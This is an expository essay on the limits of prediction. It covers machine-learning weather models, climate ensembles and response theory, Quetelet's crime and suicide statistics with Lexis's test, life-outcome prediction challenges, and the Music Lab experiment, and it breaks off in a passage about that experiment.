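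Machine-learning models, which learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, have reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used Google DeepMind's GraphCast model to run forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they compared the forecast with what had happened, adjusted the starting temperatures, winds and humidity to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The mean squared error at ten days fell by 86 percent, and by at least 77 percent in every case. In 61 forecasts run with more precise arithmetic, skill lasted 27.5 days by the usual standard.

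Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting state of GraphCast's forecasts using the weather the model was supposed to predict, so these were not real forecasts. The adjustments might also have compensated for GraphCast's own faults instead of correcting errors in the observed starting state. To test this, they gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a differently built model. The adjustments reduced the error at four days by 21 percent in Pangu-Weather and 62 percent in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only some of the adjusted data, which may explain part of the gap.

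A follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), weakened the case further. Vonich and Hakim kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 dates. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 percent, almost as much as the 79 percent from changing the starting state, so a good fit does not show that the starting state was right. When they accepted only changes to the starting state that also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, the improvement from the starting state alone fell to 31 percent in GraphCast and rose from 14 to 21 percent in Pangu-Weather. They now doubt their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result as evidence that the atmosphere is predictable for longer than scientists had thought.

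Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, give another reason for doubt. None of the models they tested realistically reproduced the very fast growth of tiny errors that is thought to limit how far ahead weather can be predicted. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, reported a similar weakness in newer models that generate many possible forecasts, though they examined only one starting date. However, Vonich and Hakim had suggested in 2025 that the models may be right, and that small-scale errors may barely affect large weather patterns.

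In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation. They trained networks on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. When the networks were given only the slow variables at widely spaced times, their errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. When they were given everything, the fast growth returned and their forecasts of the slow variables became about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. The version that advances 24 hours at a time had skill for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the hourly version. Some of that drop may be due to faults in the hourly version, since it also generated unrealistic small-scale variation.

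Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the coarser models learn the average effect of small-scale motion without inheriting its errors. This would explain why they forecast large patterns so well. It also means that a model can lack an instability that the real system has, so we cannot infer from GraphCast's slow error growth whether the atmosphere's predictability limit is longer than two weeks. The limit may still be longer, but nobody has yet found the improved starting states without knowing what weather followed.

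Other researchers have stopped forecasting the details at long range. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to predict only the slowly varying parts of the weather. It roughly matched the leading physics-based system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and beat it on several measures for forecasts five to six weeks ahead. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes a model trained on over 10,000 years of simulated weather that makes a long-range forecast in a single step, with skill comparable to the European system's.

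Good short-range forecasts do not guarantee good long-run statistics. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine leading machine-learning models for a simulated year each. In some runs, values grew without limit, and in others they drifted away from realistic levels. In a third type of failure, the seasonal cycle disappeared, although it is the easiest part of the climate to predict.

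## Forty simulated Earths and the effect of a known push

Winters in Fairbanks, Alaska, warmed by about three degrees Celsius between 1963 and 2012. Climate scientists can't rerun those fifty years without the extra greenhouse gases to find out how much of the warming the gases caused. But they can make that comparison in a model, where they choose the outside push and can repeat the same decades as often as their computers allow. An ensemble is a set of such runs, each starting from a slightly different state.

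### One model and one set of greenhouse gases

The US National Center for Atmospheric Research produced the CESM Large Ensemble using the Community Earth System Model (CESM). Snider (2016), in *40 Earths*, reports that scientists used the model to simulate the years 1920 to 2100 forty times, with starting temperatures that differed by less than a trillionth of a degree.

*The Community Earth System Model (CESM) Large Ensemble Project* (Kay, Deser and colleagues, 2015) describes the design and the first 30 runs. The model simulates the air, ocean, land and sea ice. The team started one run in 1850 and copied its complete state on 1 January 1920. For 28 of the other 29 runs, they changed only the air temperatures, by about 10⁻¹⁴ degrees, the size of the computer's rounding errors. For the remaining run, they shifted the ocean temperatures by one day. Every run then received the same greenhouse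 gases and other outside influences, with historical values up to 2005 and a high-emission scenario called RCP8.5 after that. The differences between runs therefore come from chaos in the model. Each run took about three weeks on a supercomputer.

Within weeks, the starting state of the atmosphere in each run no longer helped predict its weather. Yet by 2100 every run had warmed by about five degrees, with a spread of only 0.4 degrees.

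The runs agree less over shorter periods. In a companion simulation with constant 1850 conditions, the global temperature sometimes rose or fell by 0.2 degrees per decade for twenty years without any push. The largest ten-year trends were about twice as big. With the historical push, some ten-year periods starting between 1990 and 2009 still showed cooling, but no twenty-year period did. No ten-year period starting between 2030 and 2049 showed cooling. Kay and colleagues used these results to interpret the slowdown in global warming that followed the mid-1990s. The observed trend was within the ensemble's range, though near the low end, so it did not show that the long-term warming had stopped.

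### Fifty winters in North America

Deser, Terray and Phillips, in *Forced and Internal Components of Winter Air Temperature Trends over North America*, compared the 30 runs over the fifty winters from 1963 to 2012. On average, the runs warmed by 0.5 to 1.5 degrees over most of the United States and by 2 to 3 degrees along the Arctic coast. Most individual runs also warmed overall, but large regions could cool in any one of them. In run 28, the northwest of the continent cooled and the southeast warmed, while in run 19 the opposite happened. The trend for Fairbanks ranged from 1.8 degrees of cooling to 6.1 degrees of warming.

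Most of these differences came from the winds. A run in which southerly winds happened to become more common over western Canada warmed more there. Averaged over all 30 runs, the trends in air pressure were close to zero, so greenhouse gases had caused little consistent change in the winds.

To measure how much the winds contributed, Deser and colleagues searched a long simulation with constant 1850 conditions for months with similar pressure patterns. The temperatures in those months showed the effect of such winds without global warming. Subtracting this effect narrowed the range for Fairbanks to between 0.1 and 2.5 degrees of warming. The researchers did a similar calculation with historical records and found that chance changes in the winds had caused 0.8 of the 2.2 degrees of winter warming observed in North America.

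This calculation can explain the warming only afterwards, because it requires knowing which winds occurred. A forecaster in 1963 with a perfect model and a perfect list of future emissions would still have had to forecast the wide range for Fairbanks.

### Separating the push from chance

Let xᵢ(t) be the temperature in run i at time t, and let N be the number of runs. Researchers estimate the forced response, the part due to the push, from the ensemble mean:

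F(t) = [x₁(t) + x₂(t) + … + x_N(t)]/N.

Internal variability is how far each run departs from that mean:

eᵢ(t) = xᵢ(t) − F(t).

A run that warms by 4 degrees when the ensemble mean warms by 1.5 thus has an internal part of 2.5 degrees.

By the 1/√N law, if the trends in single runs have a standard deviation σ, the mean of N independent runs still has a typical error of σ/√N. Suppose a researcher wants the effect of a push, d, to be at least twice this error. Then

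N = (2σ/d)².

| Size of the effect compared with σ | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Twice as large | 1 |
| Equal | 4 |
| Half | 16 |
| A quarter | 64 |
| A tenth | 400 |

These numbers assume that the researcher already knows what would happen without the push. If the researcher has to estimate that from a second ensemble of the same size, each ensemble needs twice as many runs, because both means contain errors. Even then, the measured effect will fall below the threshold about half the time, and a good chance of detecting it requires roughly doubling the runs again. At three weeks each, 400 runs would take 23 years one after another.

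Deser and colleagues found that the forced response in the winter trends in North America was on average 1.3 times the standard deviation between runs. Three runs are enough to detect that. If a push a tenth as strong had a tenth of the effect, detecting it would take about 240 runs. Kay and colleagues compared heatwaves in the 2010s and the 2040s, and found statistically significant increases nearly everywhere when they used all 30 runs, but in far fewer places when they used only one.

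An ensemble mean can also include changes that the push did not cause. The CESM runs all began with essentially the same ocean, so a slow ocean swing already under way in 1920 could affect all of them together, and averaging would not remove it. Drótos and Bódai, in *On defining climate by means of an ensemble*, warn that if the results depend on how a research group starts its runs, each group will have its own "personal climate". They propose fixing the state of the slowest parts of the system and waiting until the faster parts no longer depend on how they started. They hope a few decades will be enough, but this works only if the fast and slow parts change on clearly different timescales.

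### Chance, models and emissions

The CESM ensemble shows how one model responds to one emission scenario. A real forecast is also uncertain because other models respond differently and because nobody knows future emissions. Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, separated these sources by adding up variances:

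total = model + internal + scenario.

They used ensembles from seven models, with 16 to 100 runs each. They left out the last five CESM runs, which were slightly too warm because of an error. The model part is the variance between the seven ensemble means. The internal part is the variance between runs of the same model, averaged over the models. For the scenario part, they calculated how far the average results of a larger collection of models differed between emission scenarios.

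For global temperature, internal variability matters most at first. Differences between models then dominate until about the middle of the century, when differences between scenarios take over. Lehner and colleagues also calculated the shares for local temperatures, averaged over ten years at a time. These are the worldwide averages for the 21 newest models they examined:

| Decade | Internal variability | Models | Scenarios |
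|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| 2045–2054 | 9% | 65% | 26% |
| 2085–2094 | 1% | 45% | 54% |

Internal variability is still about the same size in degrees by the 2090s, but its share shrinks because the other two sources grow so much. The shares depend on the collection of models. In an older collection, whose models disagreed less and whose scenarios separated earlier, scenarios already accounted for 31 percent in the first decade.

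For rainfall, by contrast, the choice of scenario matters little in most places throughout the century. Internal variability still accounts for more than 70 percent of the uncertainty in winter rain near Seattle at the century's end. For summer rain in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, it accounts for about 40 to 80 percent of the uncertainty over the first half of the century, depending on the model used for the estimate.

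Researchers with only one run per model can easily mistake chance for disagreement between models. An earlier method drew a smooth curve through each run and treated the curve as the forced response. Lehner and colleagues tested it by pretending that runs of a single model came from different models, so a perfect method would have found no disagreement. For temperatures in the British Isles, the false disagreement made up as much as half of the total uncertainty. Kay and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared single runs from 38 models. In many regions, winter temperature trends differed no more between those models than between runs of CESM alone. A planner who sees such models disagree may think the science is unsettled, when the runs might differ only by chance.

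### Predicting the effect of a planned push

Running a new ensemble for every possible path of emissions would take a lot of computing time. With response theory, which the mathematical physicist David Ruelle developed for chaotic systems, researchers can use one set of test runs to predict the average effect of each of many different pushes.

A small push eventually changes every storm, so its effect on a single run is as unpredictable as the weather. Ruelle proved that in a certain class of idealised chaotic systems, the averages still change smoothly with the push, so halving a small enough push roughly halves its effect on them. The proof does not cover the real climate, so physicists have to assume that large chaotic systems behave, for practical purposes, like the idealised ones.

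Next, as a test push, researchers suddenly double the carbon dioxide (CO2) in many runs of a model and record the average warming after each year. The slope of the average warming plotted against time is called the Green function, G. It describes how strongly a brief push affects the average a given time later.

The researchers can then predict the effect of any other path of CO2. Let f(t) be the strength of the planned push at time t, as a fraction of the push from a full doubling. The predicted change in the average is

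change(t) = ∫₀^∞ G(s) f(t − s) ds.

This operation, called convolution, adds up the delayed effects of all the earlier pushes. Suppose a sudden doubling of CO2 eventually warms a model by 4.9 degrees, and the remaining warming shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 25 years. Now suppose CO2 instead rises by 1 percent a year, so that it doubles in 70 years. Each year adds about the same push, because the warming effect depends on the logarithm of the concentration. We can treat the rise as 70 small steps, each eventually causing 0.07 degrees of warming. A step taken 50 years ago has caused 86 percent of its warming, but one taken five years ago has caused only 18 percent. Together, the steps cause about 3.3 degrees of warming by the time CO2 has doubled, with another 1.6 degrees still to come.

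Lucarini, Ragone and Lunkeit (2016), in *Predicting Climate Change using Response Theory*, tested the method on a simplified climate model with about 100,000 variables. They took 200 starting states, ten years apart, from a long run with constant CO2. From each state, they suddenly doubled CO2 and ran the model for 200 years, then calculated the Green functions from the average results. They then predicted the effect of CO2 rising by 1 percent a year until it had doubled, and checked the prediction against 200 new runs.

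The method predicted global temperature and rainfall well, apart from a slight underestimate between about 40 and 60 years. It also predicted the temperature pattern well in most regions. Near the poles it underestimated the warming, because melting sea ice exposes dark water that absorbs more sunlight, so the warming grows faster than the push. It predicted local rainfall much less well, because a warmer climate shifts the tropical rain belt and the storm tracks, and scaling a fixed response up or down cannot reproduce such shifts.

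The number of test runs mattered more for rainfall too. When Lucarini and colleagues used 20 runs instead of 200, their predictions of global temperature barely changed, but only some of their predictions of global rainfall still fell within the range of the direct simulations.

### Why natural fluctuations are not enough

It would be easier to learn the effect of a push without making one. Physicists can do this for a gas in equilibrium, using the fluctuation-dissipation theorem to calculate the response to a small push from the gas's natural fluctuations. But the atmosphere is not in equilibrium, because sunlight keeps driving it.

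Gritsun and Lucarini (2017), in *Fluctuations, Response, and Resonances in a Simple Atmospheric Model*, show that predicting a system's response from its natural fluctuations can fail badly. Their model of the northern hemisphere's winds has 231 variables. They changed the height of its mountains in 15,000 runs and averaged the results. The winds responded with a wave that repeated every 2.6 days, although nothing like it appears in the model's natural fluctuations.

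Gritsun and Lucarini attribute the surprise to the direction of the push. In some directions, small disturbances grow, and the model's natural fluctuations constantly move it along these directions. In others, disturbances die out, so the effect of a push there can't be seen in the undisturbed model. Changing the mountains pushed the model substantially in directions where disturbances die out. Changing the friction at the ground pushed it almost entirely in directions where they grow, and the response looked much more like the natural variability. Estimates based on natural fluctuations were inaccurate in both cases but clearly worse for the mountains.

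An actor who wants to change an aggregate therefore needs a test push or a good model. Researchers can run randomised trials on thousands of people, but they have only one Earth, so they must rely on models to study it. Some errors in a model affect every run. None of the first 30 CESM runs showed the surface of the Southern Ocean cooling as much as it did in recent decades, but Kay and colleagues could not tell for certain whether such a mismatch means that the model is wrong or that 30 runs are too few.

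### Average effects and single outcomes

Even with a perfect model, an actor can know the average effect of a push without knowing what it will do in the one world that occurs. Suppose a push shifts a town's fifty-year winter trend by 1.3 standard deviations, the average figure for North America. If the trends follow a bell curve, the town's trend will run opposite to the push in about one world in ten.

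More runs barely improve this forecast. The error in predicting a single world combines its own internal variability, σ, with the error in the ensemble mean, σ/√N. Together they make

σ√(1 + 1/N).

With 30 runs, this is only 1.7 percent larger than it would be with infinitely many. According to Snider, Deser calls the remaining uncertainty "irreducible".

How much this matters depends on the goal. An actor who wants to raise global temperature by 2100, and can supply the emissions in the CESM scenario, would get nearly the same result in every run. One who wants milder winters in Fairbanks by 2012 may not get them, even though both goals concern long-term averages. Someone who could push a thousand separate climates could count on the average effect, but people on a single planet can't because they get only one outcome.

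An actor could also watch the results and adjust the push, but this helps only once the actor can distinguish the results from chance. In Lucarini and colleagues' simplified model, global temperature typically varies by 0.24 degrees from year to year. They treat the average response as clearly outside the normal range once it reaches twice that, 0.48 degrees. For a single run they require 0.96 degrees, because each run also has its own fluctuations, and they note that "we live in one of such realizations". In the worked example above, where CO2 rises by 1 percent a year, the average warming reaches 0.48 degrees after about 21 years and 0.96 degrees after about 32. An actor who waits for clear evidence from one world therefore waits about eleven years longer than one who could observe the ensemble average.

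### Strong pushes and tipping points

Response theory in its simplest form assumes that the effect is proportional to the push. Gritsun and Lucarini isolated the proportional part by raising the mountains in one ensemble, lowering them by the same amount in another, and taking half the difference between the results. With changes of up to 30 percent, the non-proportional part was in some cases almost twice as large as the proportional part. A single strong push produces both parts together, so scaling up the effect of a weak push does not predict the result.

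A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small extra push moves a system into a very different state. The Atlantic overturning circulation may have one. It carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Rain and meltwater dilute the northern water and make it lighter, which slows the sinking. A slower current brings less salt, so the northern water becomes lighter still.

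A simplified version of a model that the oceanographer Henry Stommel published in 1961 shows how this can produce a sudden collapse. Let the flow be 1 when no fresh water enters the north, and let s measure how much dilution slows it, so that the flow is 1 − s. The current removes the dilution at a rate s(1 − s). In a steady state this must equal the inflow of fresh water, w, which gives

flow = [1 + √(1 − 4w)]/2.

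An inflow of 0.01 reduces the flow by about 0.01. Extrapolating from this test gives a flow of 0.76 at an inflow of 0.24, but the model's value is 0.60. At an inflow of 0.26, the extrapolation gives 0.74, but the model's northward circulation has collapsed because s(1 − s) cannot exceed 0.25. A flow in the opposite direction, about a fifth as strong as the original, replaces it. Reducing the inflow to 0.24 does not restore the old circulation.

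An ensemble mean can mislead near such a threshold. With an inflow of 0.24, the model has two stable states, with flows of 0.60 and −0.20. If half the runs are in each state, the mean flow is 0.20, which occurs in none of them. Drótos and Bódai also warn that when a slow part of the climate can switch between regimes, there may be no single distribution of runs that defines the climate.

Systems often recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach a tipping point. In the Stommel model, recovery at an inflow of 0.24 is five times slower than with no inflow. Lucarini and colleagues note that slowly fading fluctuations can be a sign of a nearby transition, and that the system's response to a push can then become extremely large. This slowing might serve as a warning, but it also reduces the number of effectively independent measurements in a record of the same length, at a time when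 an observer needs more of them.

Predicting the date of a collapse is harder than recognising the danger. Suppose the inflow is now 0.15 and rises by 0.001 a year. It will cross the threshold of 0.25 in a hundred years. If the true threshold is 10 percent lower or higher, it will cross in 75 or 125 years instead. Climate scientists still disagree about how close the real circulation is to a threshold, and no one knows in advance exactly how fast Greenland's ice will melt.

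## Crime, suicide and birth statistics since Quetelet

In the 1820s, the French Ministry of Justice began publishing yearly tables of criminal trials. Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer used to averaging imprecise observations, applied the same method to these tables. The yearly totals hardly changed, even though every crime had its own circumstances and many murders followed a sudden quarrel.

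### The French court tables

Quetelet's *Research on the Propensity for Crime at Different Ages*, which appeared in 1831, contains these counts from the assize courts, which tried the more serious crimes:

| Year | Accused | Convicted | Conviction rate | Accused of crimes against persons | Accused of crimes against property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1826 | 6,988 | 4,348 | 62.2% | 1,907 | 5,081 |
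| 1827 | 6,929 | 4,236 | 61.1% | 1,911 | 5,018 |
| 1828 | 7,396 | 4,551 | 61.5% | 1,844 | 5,552 |
| 1829 | 7,373 | 4,475 | 60.7% | 1,791 | 5,582 |

No year's total differed from the four-year average by more than 3.4 percent. Sentences were also regular, with about 280 people sent to forced labour for life each year and about 1,050 for a fixed term. Quetelet called this a budget of scaffolds and prisons, which France met more regularly than its financial one. The number of death sentences, however, fell from year to year. The French lawyer André-Michel Guerry, whose study appeared in 1833, also found that results in different parts of the country repeated themselves each year.

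Quetelet, in *A Treatise on Man and the Development of His Faculties*, added that murderers used the same weapons in the same proportions. The yearly totals from 1826 to 1829 were 241, 234, 227 and 231 murders. Killers used guns in 56, 64, 60 and 61 of these cases and knives in 39, 40, 34 and 46.

Quetelet predicted that in 1830, as before, one inhabitant in 4,463 would face trial and the courts would convict 61 percent of those tried. If the real figures were noticeably different, he would conclude that some cause had changed. But no one could test this reasoning without first working out how much the figures would vary if the causes stayed the same. According to the encyclopedia entry *Lexis, Wilhelm*, the economist John Maynard Keynes complained in 1921 that Quetelet and others had asserted, with little evidence, that such statistics were stable.

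### The average man

Quetelet summarised a population by its "average man", whom he called a fictitious being. The average man has the population's average height and lifespan, and also its average propensity for crime, meaning the probability that someone in given circumstances will commit a crime. He thought nobody could measure this propensity for a single person, who might commit no crime during the study, but that it was easy to measure for a whole age group. French men aged 21 to 25 were about as numerous as those aged 35 to 40, but the courts tried the two groups for theft in a ratio of five to three, so he took their propensities for theft to be in the same ratio.

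An average can be useful even if it matches no individual case. Quetelet pointed out that the average summer temperature in Paris is 18 degrees, although the thermometer is almost always above or below that. But he also treated the average as an ideal, and large deviations from it as ugliness, illness or vice. The mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot objected that the averages of several traits may not even describe a possible individual. For example, triangles with sides 3, 4, 5 and 5, 12, 13 are both right triangles, but a triangle with their average sides, 4, 8 and 9, is not.

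Crime totals repeated themselves whatever individuals intended, so Quetelet looked for the causes in society. His most controversial conclusion, about responsibility, was that society prepares the ground for crimes "and the criminal is the instrument" (translated in MacTutor's *Adolphe Quetelet on crime*). He found this comforting, because better institutions and education could then reduce crime.

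### Lost letters and suicide rates

The historian Henry Thomas Buckle took the idea further in *History of Civilization in England* (1857). He reported that every year about the same proportion of letter writers in London and Paris forgot to address their letters. The post office could therefore predict how many undeliverable letters it would receive, though not who would send them. Buckle also reported 266, 256, 247, 213 and 229 suicides in London for the years 1846 to 1850. He concluded that in a given state of society, a certain number of people must kill themselves.

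The French sociologist Émile Durkheim compared whole countries in *Suicide* (1897). These are some of his figures for yearly suicides per million inhabitants:

| Country | 1866–1870 | 1871–1875 | 1874–1878 |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 67 | 66 | 69 |
| France | 135 | 150 | 160 |
| Saxony | 293 | 267 | 334 |

The countries' suicide rates differed from each other far more than any of them changed over time. Durkheim inferred that each society has its own tendency to suicide, which depends on such things as how closely it binds its members together. He did not think the average man could explain this tendency. The average person does not commit suicide, so that person's qualities don't explain why a few people do.

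Still, the French rate rose by nearly a fifth in about eight years. To decide whether such a series is stable, we need to know how much it would vary by chance.

### Lexis's test

The German economist Wilhelm Lexis devised a test for this in the 1870s. He compared the observed spread of a yearly figure with the spread that independent coin tosses would give if the coin's bias never changed. Here is the calculation for the number of people accused in France:

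1. The average is 7,171 a year in a population of 32 million, so each inhabitant has a chance p of about 1 in 4,460.
2. If N inhabitants each face that chance independently, the standard deviation of the yearly total is √(Np(1 − p)), or about 85.
3. The actual totals differ from their average by −184, −243, +225 and +202. Square these, add them, divide by three (one less than the number of years) and take the square root. The result is 247.
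4. The ratio of the observed spread to the chance spread is 247/85, or 2.9.

A ratio near 1 is what chance would produce. A higher ratio means that the underlying rate changed or that people's actions were linked. For a conviction rate among n defendants, the chance spread is √(p(1 − p)/n). Applying the test to the rest of Quetelet's table gives:

| Series, 1826–1829 | Observed spread | Chance spread | Ratio |
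|---|---|---|---|
| All accused | 247 | 85 | 2.9 |
| Accused of crimes against property | 300 | 73 | 4.1 |
| Accused of crimes against persons | 57 | 43 | 1.3 |
| Conviction rate | 0.65 points | 0.57 points | 1.1 |

With four years of data, independent tosses would give a ratio between about 0.3 and 1.8 in 95 percent of cases. The conviction rate and crimes against persons are therefore consistent with chance, but property crimes clearly are not.

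Quetelet was right that the totals were steady. Subtracting the chance variance from the observed variance leaves a standard deviation of about 232 for the underlying number of accused, only 3 percent of the average. But the totals varied much more than they would have if individuals had acted independently with fixed propensities. The formula for correlated parts gives a correlation of about one in four million between any two inhabitants as enough to produce all the excess variance. A bad harvest or a new policy on prosecution could easily cause a correlation of that size.

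Small totals pass the test too easily. The ratio for the London suicides is about 1.4, which is within the range that chance could produce over five years. But chance alone makes a yearly total of 242 vary by 6 percent, enough to hide a 3 percent change in the underlying rate. Quetelet's counts of murders by weapon have the same problem.

Lexis found that most social statistics varied more than chance alone would explain. The main exception was the proportion of boys among newborns. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, an early textbook, also reports that the number of boys fits the coin-toss formula fairly well across different places, and even better over time in one place. In the Swiss figures for 1896 to 1925 in Willigens (1927), the share of boys had a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points. That is the spread chance alone would give for Switzerland's roughly 85,000 births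 a year.

Even this ratio is not perfectly constant. A *statistical study of the sex ratio at birth* found that England and Wales averaged 1,043 boys per 1,000 girls over nearly a century, with a peak of 1,060 just after the First World War. The yearly ratio had a standard deviation of 5.7, but with some 800,000 births a year, chance alone would give only about 2.3. Switzerland had too few births for its data to show a drift of this size reliably.

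According to the textbook, passing the test also does not prove that the events are independent, since positive and negative links between them can cancel out. Sheynin (2019) notes in *Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz. The theory of population* that the Russian statistician Chuprov eventually rejected Lexis's test.

### Free will

Some readers accused Quetelet of fatalism. If anyone could predict the number of murders next year, they thought, the murderers had no choice. Quetelet replied that he expected crime to stay the same only while its causes did, and that those causes included laws and education. He also denied that his laws applied to isolated individuals. An insurer can use a mortality table to estimate how many customers will die this year, but not when a particular customer will die.

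This answers the objection, although Buckle's "must" invited confusion. The yearly total results from what people do and doesn't make them do it. If a thief changes his mind on 31 December, nobody else has to steal in his place to make up the total. Hankins (1908), in *Adolphe Quetelet as Statistician*, similarly held that the regularities "exert no compulsion over the individual".

Stable rates don't prove that people have free will either, since the deterministic logistic map also has a steady long-run average, so both sides of the debate can accept Quetelet's tables.

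### Predicting individual lives

Quetelet knew almost nothing about each defendant. Modern researchers have far more data, so perhaps they can predict what happens to particular people.

Matthew Salganik and his co-authors tested this in the Fragile Families Challenge, reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They used a survey of more than 4,200 American families. Interviewers visited or called the families six times over 15 years, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). The 160 teams received thousands of variables from the child's birth to age nine, plus six outcomes at age 15 for some of the families. They had to predict those outcomes for the other families. The outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's perseverance or "grit", material hardship in the household, eviction, a parent or other carer losing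 a job, and a carer taking part in job training.

The score, R², is the fraction by which a model reduces the squared error compared with guessing the average for everyone, so a perfect model scores 1 and guessing the average scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even an R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only 11 percent smaller. The best models did only modestly better than a simple benchmark that Salganik and his co-authors built from four variables: the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

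The total number of evictions is much easier to predict. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* gives the eviction rate in the Challenge's training data as 6 percent. If evictions are independent, a forecaster who knows only this rate can expect about 250 among 4,200 families, with a typical error of about 15. Even with thousands of facts about each family, the best models could barely predict which ones would be evicted.

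Researchers disagree about why. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists several possible explanations, including faulty theories of child development, outcomes that are inherently unpredictable, and samples too small for machine learning. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families in depth to look for explanations in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). Their preprint, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), separates irreducible error from learning error. Irreducible error remains even if an algorithm makes the best possible use of the available variables. For example, a car accident at age 12 cannot appear in data that stop at age nine. Learning error arises because the algorithm was trained on too few families to find the best rule, so a larger sample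 can reduce it.

The six outcomes do not appear to have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes from the same survey, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The median improvement over a single-variable model was 0.01.

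Some outcomes were much more predictable. The R² was 0.63 for whether the child's biological parents were married to each other, 0.62 for height and 0.53 for household income. But these outcomes mostly change slowly, and a model that used only a child's sex and relative height at age nine predicted height about as well as the winning model. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) warns of a similar illusion in predictions of scientists' careers. The h-index, a popular measure of success, accumulates over a career, so a model can predict it well without detecting future potential.

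Cantrell and colleagues also tested whether combining a person's answers makes outcomes easier to predict. They expected a teenager's overall grades to be easier to predict than whether she gets an A in mathematics, because accidents in single subjects should cancel out. Composite measures, such as a hardship score averaged from 11 questions, had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes. Averaging one person's answers therefore helps a little, but far less than averaging over thousands of people. The same illness or family breakdown can affect many of a person's answers, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

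Two studies offer evidence against this pessimism. Savcisens and colleagues, in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, trained a model similar to a language model on Danish government registers and reported that it predicted early death much better than earlier methods. *Large language models predict cognition and education* describes using childhood essays by Britons born in 1958 to predict their ability and schooling, with results close to or better than those from genetic data or expert assessments. Its results come from one generation in one country, and ability and schooling are probably more stable over time than evictions.

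Cantrell and colleagues cite a Dutch comparison by Sivak and colleagues (2026), in which data from a small survey gave better predictions of births and adoptions than data from a huge government register, largely because the survey data included whether people intended to have children. The low scores in the Fragile Families Challenge therefore do not show a general limit on how well lives can be predicted. Cantrell and colleagues had not yet tested the newest methods and call their likely performance an open question. But even a perfect method could not use events that happen after data collection ends.

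### When the rates change

Quetelet could count only the crimes that reached the courts. He admitted that his conclusions would be "false and absurd" unless these were a nearly constant share of all crimes. If the police catch 60 percent of thieves instead of 50, the number of accused rises by a fifth even if the number of thieves stays the same. Suicide figures have a similar weakness, since officials may mistake a suicide for an accident or an accident for a suicide.

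Political and economic shocks can also change the rates themselves. In France, murders with guns rose to 88 in 1831, the year after a revolution, and murders with swords and daggers rose to 30. In the previous five years, they had never exceeded 64 and 15. Durkheim reported that suicides in Vienna rose from 153 in 1873, the year of a stock market crash, to 216 in 1874. Chance alone would typically have changed the total by fewer than 20.

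Conviction rates depended heavily on the law. In the Low Countries, which used the French criminal code but had no juries, courts convicted 84 or 85 percent of those accused of serious crimes, compared with 61 percent in France. Quetelet could not tell whether the judges were harsher than jurors or the prosecutors were more careful about whom they charged.

A French jury reform gave clearer evidence. Until 1831, seven of the twelve jurors could be enough to convict. Parliament then required eight. In 1837 the mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson found that the conviction rate had fallen from 61 to 54 percent in a year, a drop about twelve times the spread expected from chance. The legislators had changed the rate substantially without knowing which defendants would go free. It helped that defendants could do little to offset the new rule, whereas firms and workers often adapt to a new economic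 policy.

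## Online experiments on songs, votes and web pages

When France changed its jury rules in 1831, the new rules applied to every court at once, so Poisson could only compare conviction rates before and after the change. A website owner can do better by showing different versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors on the same day. The groups then differ only in the version they see and in chance variation, which matters very little with enough visitors.

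### Eight copies of a music market

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Most participants were Americans under 25. A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, so the worlds began alike and then diverged, as the simulated Earths did.

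The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world and 1,400 in the independent group. In the first experiment, every visitor saw the songs in a random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a list with the most downloaded songs at the top, which encouraged copying. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that a visitor to one of the eight worlds had about a 20 percent chance of listening to the most popular song in the first experiment and almost 50 percent in the second.

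Copying made success more unequal. The Gini coefficient in the table is 0 when all songs have the same share of downloads and close to 1 when a single song has nearly all of them.

| Experiment | Independent group | Eight worlds with download counts |
|---|---|---|
| First (random order) | 0.24 | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Second (sorted by popularity) | 0.19 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

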